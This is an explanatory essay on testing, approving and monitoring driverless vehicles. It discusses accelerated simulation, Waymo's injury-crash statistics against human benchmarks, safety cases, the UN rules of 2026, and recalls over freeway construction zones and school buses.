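In moving traffic, the correction has many steps. At each moment, Liu and colleagues weight a simulated driver's action by dividing its probability in real life by its probability in the simulator. If a driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting in on a real road and a 1 in 10 chance in the simulator, the weight for that action is 0.01. If the same driver then brakes hard, with a 1 in 100 chance in real life and a 1 in 2 chance in the simulator, the weight is 0.02. A crash that follows both actions counts as 0.01 × 0.02, or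 0.0002 of a crash.

The software decides which simulated drivers should misbehave by estimating how likely each manoeuvre is to cause a crash. It makes this estimate using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. That is a sensible substitute, but a driverless car may fail where a person wouldn't. If it does, the simulator will rarely create the situations the car handles worst, and testers may need a huge number of runs before their estimate of the crash rate settles.

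The events are so rare that training the simulated drivers is also difficult. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) points out that the amount of data needed often grows dramatically as an event becomes rarer. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Shuo Feng and colleagues addressed this by removing the uneventful moments from the training data and joining the dangerous ones together. They then tested a real car on physical tracks, with virtual traffic around it. They reported that their method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

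*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) builds the stand-in driver by combining several driver models and adjusting the weight of each, with extra attention to the situations where the models and the car under test differ most. The demonstration covered overtaking, a much simpler problem than driving in a whole city.

Liu and colleagues, including Feng, used accelerated testing for the simulated laps of Mcity in which Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Ordinary simulation would easily have revealed such a high crash rate, so the result is only weak evidence that the method can accurately measure the safety of a car that drives nearly as well as a person.

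All of these methods need a good model of real traffic. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimated number of such crashes will be half what it should be. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) warns that simulated dangerous drivers may behave and move unlike real ones, and may produce the wrong mix of crashes. To correct this, it guides the simulated drivers with records of real crashes that match the scene.

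*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures what share of all possible scenarios is dangerous for a car, regardless of how likely each one is, so it doesn't need a traffic model. This measure can help engineers compare two versions of a car, but regulators can't use it to predict how many people will get hurt. A car that fails in a thousand bizarre situations would look worse than one that fails in one everyday situation.

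### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo, they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes instead of the more than 1,000 expected at the human rate. Crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

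| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers hit each other, each has had a crash, and Waymo counts its own cars the same way.

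The researchers then raise the human injury figure because, by a national estimate, about 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. They also give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. They can't adjust for time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by hour.

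The benchmark describes the average driver, so it is easier to beat than one based on competent, careful drivers. Waymo explains that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The company also says that these figures are not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough.

### What independent researchers found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. To account for unreported crashes without raising the human figure, they read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel.

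Teoh and colleagues calculated that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, over about 50 million miles to the end of 2024. Their injury figure is close to Waymo's own, which is reassuring because the methods are so different. But their method relies on subjective judgements, and the mileage still comes from Waymo. No other company publishes enough mileage for a similar comparison.

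The two studies' figures differ much more for San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and didn't adjust for unreported crashes or for the busy streets where Waymo works. Their figure is probably too low for a fair comparison, but it shows how much the size of the reduction depends on Waymo's adjustments. Waymo's latest rate would still be about half of 1.27.

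Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 cars were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as crashes that cause injuries. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

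Both studies found a smaller improvement when another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo. In the company's data, front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. They have fallen by only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions at junctions. The other driver is usually the one who fails to stop, but the figures can't show whether needless braking by the Waymo contributed.

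### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo reports about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from the benchmark. It doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the human rate Teoh and colleagues found, average drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been in only two, their true rate could still be as high as the human one.

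People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, as the figures for human drivers do.

A city's safety record can also look perfect because few crashes were expected in the first place. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars in Atlanta had 86% fewer injury crashes over their first 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant result. By June they had driven 8.6 million miles there without a serious injury, which the company's table lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, and there is about a one in seven chance that they would have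 had none by luck.

The EU's suggested limit is harder still to verify. At 30 km/h, 271 million miles takes about 14.6 million hours, less than half the time needed even with a clean record. Waymo has therefore also recreated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that people cause, but the simulations can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

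### After an update

Waymo combines the miles from every version of its software because splitting them would leave too few for each version. The combined miles fairly describe what the service has done so far, but they are weaker evidence about the version a passenger will ride in tomorrow.

Waymo's fleet now drives about 4 million miles a week and, at its current rate, should have about three injury crashes in that time. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, there would be about 15, so the company would probably notice within a week, though only after people had been hurt. A change in the rate of serious-injury crashes would take much longer to see, because even human drivers would have fewer than one in 4 million miles.

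Some faults would never appear in these figures. The school-bus fault caused no collisions, and the car that drove into flood water, leading to one of Waymo's 2026 recalls, had no one in it.

Evidence gathered before a software update still has some value if engineers can show what the update changed. They can run the new version through the situations the old one faced and compare their decisions. If these differ only around school buses, the record on motorway merges probably still applies, but the company needs new evidence about school buses. EU rules require each recorded event, such as a collision or an emergency stop, to identify the software version in use, so a regulator can ask for the current version's record separately.

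### In a new city

Waymo has beaten the benchmark in all five areas it has analysed, which is good evidence that its cars' performance doesn't depend on conditions in one place. In June 2026 it presented Atlanta, which was newly added, as part of the same strong record. But if each area counts as one trial, five passes in five are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% in new areas. Waymo also chose the areas, and none of them gets much snow.

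Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo does not yet operate. Quartz (2026) reports a similar reservation from analysts, who noted that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

Early figures for Austin show how little the first few months in a city can establish. The crash rate was 3% higher than the human one, but this came from just two crashes, so nobody in 2024 had good reason to say that the cars drove either well or badly there. By June 2026, with 21 million miles, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes in the city.

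A company could make its claim about a new city easier to test by publishing a prediction beforehand. Waymo planned to expand in 2026 to London, where cars drive on the left and the streets are older and narrower. A correct prediction of the injury rate for its first million miles there would be better evidence of its understanding than another good average. If the prediction were wrong, regulators would know to be more careful about the next city.

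### People the average leaves out

Waymo reports that injury crashes have fallen by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, which gives no sign that its cars have shifted risk onto any of these groups. But it gives no separate figures for children or wheelchair users.

Suppose wheelchair users make up one in 100 of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure. Waymo's benchmark predicts 93 pedestrian injury crashes for human drivers, so about one would involve a wheelchair user. If the cars were three times as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, there would be about three such crashes. The total for all pedestrians would still be no more than about ten, an 89% reduction. A regulator who looked only at the wheelchair crashes couldn't be sure there was a problem either, because three or more would happen by chance about 7% of the time even if the cars were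 no worse than human drivers.

More miles of driving would eventually provide enough evidence, but only through more injuries. More detailed crash reports would help sooner, particularly for children, who are hit often enough to produce meaningful figures. The reports could record the age of the person hit and whether they were using a wheelchair, a white stick or a pram.

Testers have to stage cases for smaller groups. The EU regulation lists wheelchair users among the people a driverless car must detect. If a car gets through 300 varied crossings by a dummy in a wheelchair without hitting it, its failure rate in similar crossings is probably no more than 1%. A 1% rate would still be high on a real street, so the tests should include difficult crossings, such as a wheelchair user coming out from behind a parked van with their head below the height where the car usually detects one.

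## Approving a machine and watching it after deployment

Several hundred successful test runs with a dummy in a wheelchair are evidence about one kind of pedestrian. Before approving a machine, an assessor has to weigh that result together with the crash record, the software inspection and all the other evidence. Regulators increasingly want the maker to assemble this evidence first, in a safety case.

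### A safety case for one pavement

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. A good one also includes any evidence the maker has found against the claim.

Suppose a company wants a 60-centimetre-wide delivery robot to make 10,000 trips a year between a bakery and a block of flats 600 metres away. The company claims that the robot, running version 4.2 of its software, poses no unreasonable risk to people on this route on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. It supports this claim with four smaller ones.

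| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot won't run into anyone | It detects people early enough to stop | 2,000 supervised trips without contact | It detected a dummy of a squatting child too late in 2 of 60 track runs |
| It is safe when it stops | People can walk round it | The pavement is at least 1.8 metres wide, except beside a bus shelter | Two people stepped into the road beside the shelter |
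| It gets help when it is stuck | A remote operator takes over | Operators answered half of 80 calls within 20 seconds | One call took nine minutes because the phone network was overloaded |
| The company will notice problems | The robot logs every contact and sudden stop | The log included all 40 contacts that testers staged | The company learned about the people in the road from a resident |

The assessor looks for ways the evidence could be true and the claim false. If the 2,000 trips took place in July and August, they show little about how the robot behaves at half past three on a school day. Even in summer, by the rule for clean records, the robot could touch someone on 0.15% of its trips, or 15 times a year.

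If the company argues that the late detections don't matter because the robot has a soft bumper, it is making a new claim that needs its own evidence. A bumper that would hit an adult's shin could hit a squatting child's face, where the industrial limit is 65 newtons, so the assessor should ask for force measurements with a child-sized dummy.

The bus shelter is a bigger problem. If it leaves 1.2 metres of pavement, the robot and a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide can't pass each other. Nobody in the trial used a wheelchair, so this danger doesn't appear in the counter-evidence. The robot could wait where the pavement is wide until the narrow stretch is clear. But adding that rule creates version 4.3, and the company has to show that the evidence from version 4.2 still applies.

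The fourth claim is probably the weakest. A pedestrian who steps into traffic to get past the robot doesn't touch it or make it stop suddenly, so the log omits the most dangerous event in the trial.

The assessor could reasonably approve the robot for use outside school travel times, provided it follows the waiting rule and someone reviews video of every encounter at the shelter for three months. If anyone stepped into the road there again, the approval would lapse until the company changed something.

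An assessor who already believes a machine is safe may not challenge its safety case hard enough. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. The review also criticised the independent adviser who should have caught the errors. People could become just as complacent about a robot after two thousand trips without an incident.

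### What the UN rules ask for

A UN forum adopted its rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026. They require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, meaning the people and procedures that find and control risks over a vehicle's whole life. Manufacturers must also show that their simulators and other test environments are credible, write a safety case, monitor and report how the cars perform in service, and fit equipment that records safety-relevant data.

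The rules have the relevant authority review the safety case and do not set fixed tests, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Authorities can also run their own tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims, which UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) discusses.

The forum adopted matching rules under two treaties because countries regulate cars in different ways. A UNECE official expects the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries that belong to the older treaty can opt out of its version, UN Regulation 185, by giving notice.

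Under that treaty, countries that apply a regulation generally accept each other's approvals. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the requirements on an authority's competence would also cover authorities that receive an approval from abroad. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain's representative replied that they would cover only the authority that grants it. Accepting foreign approvals avoids much duplicated work, but if one authority misjudges a safety case, its mistake can affect roads in many countries. Manufacturers also have a reason to apply to whichever authority asks the easiest questions.

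The rules are likely to change. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". In October the European Commission proposed several additions, including an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan seems overdue, because a stranded fleet can block an entire district.

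### China and the United States

China supported the UN rules but wanted more detail. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its representative described a national regulation in January 2026 that builds on the UN draft and adds "more detailed provisions". A mandatory Chinese standard followed in August. When a standard specifies more in advance, approval depends less on how well an assessor can judge a manufacturer's argument.

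In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves a driverless car before it goes on the road. NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds a defect. States can require permits, as California does. NHTSA also plans a rule called *ADS Performance Assessment* (ADS stands for automated driving system), which would create objective, repeatable tests of driving skills. These could resemble Mcity's test of 14 skills.

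The American plan comes closest to a driving test. But the United States also backed the UN rules. The two approaches are compatible because a manufacturer could include standard test results in its safety case.

### An argument or an examination

A safety case can cover dangers that no standard test would include. A national test for delivery robots, for example, would not cover that particular bus shelter. A safety case also suits new kinds of machine, because the maker can choose evidence that fits the design. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed the UN rules partly because they don't favour any technology or type of service.

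In a safety case, the maker chooses the claims, the evidence and, worst of all, the counter-evidence. The assessor may have only a few weeks to review a machine that the maker's engineers have spent years on. Companies tend to keep safety cases confidential, so outsiders can't check them. Two robots are also hard to compare if one company's case relies on 2,000 trips in summer and the other's on 500 in winter.

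A fixed test avoids these problems. If every delivery robot had to undergo the same 60 runs with a squatting child, the public could see that one failed twice and another never did. But a fixed test can miss important situations. None of the 14 Mcity skills involves road works, a school bus or a police officer directing traffic, so a car could pass all 14 and still make every mistake that led to Waymo's school-bus and freeway recalls.

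Regulators could use a fixed examination for hazards that almost every machine of a type will meet, and a safety case for the rest. They could also pay a separate team to look for evidence against the safety case. A team paid for finding the wheelchair problem is more likely to find it than engineers whose launch would be delayed by it.

### Reports, restrictions and recalls

Once a machine is in service, the regulator depends on hearing about its mistakes. On the day of the Santa Monica collision, Waymo told NHTSA that its car had hit a child, and it filed the formal report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The system for these reports covers crashes, so it misses dangerous choices that don't lead to one. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first school-bus investigation, lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. Regulators also need reports of near misses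 and serious violations, including ones that only a bystander noticed.

The quickest response to a newly discovered danger is usually to narrow the operational domain. After the flood-water incident, Waymo had restricted all affected vehicles by 20 April 2026, while engineers were still working on a permanent remedy. Restrictions can work before anyone understands the fault. If cars drive unsafely on freeways for unknown reasons, the operator can still prevent the danger by keeping them off freeways.

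A company that recalls its own driverless fleet usually sends the cars new software instead of taking them to a garage. It sometimes does this before filing the recall paperwork. Waymo filed the school-bus recall on 10 December 2025, more than three weeks after the last car had received the update. The formal recall still matters because it puts a description of the defect on the public record and lets the regulator investigate if the repair fails.

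All of the repaired software needs testing, not just the part that changed. The school-bus fault came from a change to prediction, and engineers who retested only prediction might have had no reason to include a school bus in their tests. Running a fixed set of important scenarios after every update would guard against this, which gives a standard examination a clear advantage over a new argument that the software is safe.

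### Into the closed lanes

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones that road authorities had planned. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

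Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two reasons, either or both of which could apply. Sometimes the cars didn't recognise the construction zone, and sometimes they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

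The repair did not stop the closed-lane incidents. Waymo later counted eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It moved briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front to slow it down. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a video of this spread widely.

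On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the Burlingame incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other cities. The company replied that there had been no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). It has also cited its 82% reduction in injury crashes, but the human benchmark behind that figure excludes freeways, so it is a poor answer to a complaint about freeway driving.

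Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem for which the company still had no permanent fix at the end of the month. The other concerned junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that this second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already completed the update for this problem on 6 November.

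To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Meanwhile, it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so its freeway driving has returned to the supervised stage.

### Tests that could have caught it

Road crews often close freeway lanes, so testers could have found this problem before the public did. A row of cones on a test track might have exposed a car that didn't recognise a closure. To expose a car that recognises the closure but gives priority to something else, testers also need a hazard in the open lane, such as a lorry braking hard or a ladder on the road, so that the gap between the cones looks like a way to avoid it.

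The number of tests needn't be large. If a car wrongly enters one closure in 20, a tester who stages 60 varied and independent closures has about a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Some closures should start just after a bend, some should have fallen cones, and some should be at night with flashing lights behind them. Ordinary supervised driving would find the fault much more slowly. The whole fleet produced 11 reported incidents in about six weeks, so a dozen supervised cars might easily have produced none in that time.

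Testers should also start a trial with the car already inside the closed lane, because the November recall covers cars that enter a closed lane and keep driving there. A car that has entered by mistake can still avoid driving on if it detects that the cones are on the wrong side, slows to walking pace and stops well short of any workers.

Waymo had 13 incidents to learn from after the spring, but the recall filing describes only the repair, not the tests that showed it worked. Before the cars went back on the freeway, an assessor should have seen those tests and added some closures to them that Waymo's engineers had never seen.

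The police incident needs a separate test. An officer may hold back traffic by driving slowly from side to side across all the lanes. An autonomous car that classifies the police car as just a slow vehicle will try to pass it. Testers could reproduce the manoeuvre on a closed track with one police car and leave the shoulder open to see whether the autonomous car uses it.

Some tests check the company more than the car. The Phoenix closures were planned, so someone had the information that would have kept the cars away. A tester could choose a real closure from the road authority's list and check whether the fleet avoids it, then stage an unlisted one to see how the cars handle it without warning.

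### The school bus and the wrong answer

Monitoring worked fairly well, if slowly, in the first school-bus failure. Waymo released the faulty software widely in mid-September 2025. On 22 September its monitoring detected the first known case, in which a car slowed for a school bus and then drove on. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause, and on 30 October the company decided to send out a fix before its next regular release, according to NHTSA. The last car was updated about two months after the wide release, and cars kept passing buses in the meantime.

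At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, counts six vehicles that passed the bus, including the Waymo.

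The car made the right decision, then changed it because an assistant gave the wrong answer. Testers who examined only the software would have passed it, and testers who gave the assistant a clear picture and plenty of time might have passed the assistant too. Testers should have had an assistant deliberately give the wrong answer. A safer design would keep the car stopped when its cameras show an extended stop arm, whatever one assistant replies, or would ask a second person. That would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a bus with a broken stop arm, which is a minor drawback.

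Under the standard that the UN has adopted, the car is not excused by the five human drivers who also passed the bus, because a competent and careful driver stops. Waymo's safety board did look at how often human drivers pass buses this way before deciding on the 2025 recall.

Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA's query into the recall will also look for the causes of the later incidents. The NTSB is investigating separately, and in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. The report may well make good recommendations, but the cars' software will have changed many times by then, so an investigation this slow can't replace a rule about when to stop.

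### Subjects of an experiment

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026), which examines the EU's 2022 regulation, argues that European regulators have made the public subjects of a continuing experiment. It starts from the problem that nobody can fully inspect or verify in a laboratory how a driverless car will behave. This is partly because companies keep secrets, few people can read the code, and learned software is hard to interpret. Eriksson adds that some behaviour emerges only when the car interacts with people and things in an open environment.

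According to Eriksson, regulators limit where self-driving cars may drive and test how the whole vehicle behaves in scenarios instead of checking each mechanism. They also rely on road tests and on monitoring cars after they go on sale, so there is no longer a clear boundary between testing a car and using it. Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology while the public lives with the result.

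Some hazards appear only once a machine is in service. For example, an officer might direct a driverless car into a junction and then disappear behind something. Testers might have thought of that case, but they can't stage all of the thousands of equally plausible combinations. If regulators demanded certainty, they would never approve anything, and people would go on dying in crashes that driverless cars might have prevented. Monitoring after approval is also not unique to machines. Doctors discover rare side effects of medicines after approval, and newly qualified drivers put other people at some risk while they learn.

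This is a good defence of monitoring, but it doesn't cover everything that regulators have left to monitoring. Lane closures and school buses are common where Waymo's cars drive. A company that discovers on a public road what it could have discovered on a test track has put the public at risk for no good reason. The comparison with medicine also supports Eriksson, because people in a drug trial agree to take part and usually hope to benefit from the drug, whereas a road worker hasn't agreed to anything and may never ride in a robotaxi.

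The stopping rules that Millar and Heppner want for public trials would help here. For example, if a dangerous behaviour returns after a recall, regulators could ban the cars from driving in the conditions where it occurs until the company passes new tests. Under such a rule, regulators could have taken Waymo's cars off the freeways in October, after the first closed-lane incident in the later count, and prevented most of the other ten.

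Suspending service would have led some passengers to take longer trips on city streets, where there are more pedestrians to hit. A regulator might therefore allow one recurrence before suspending service if the first incident was minor. But it should set that limit before the cars go back on the road, when neither the company nor the regulator knows which incident it will apply to.
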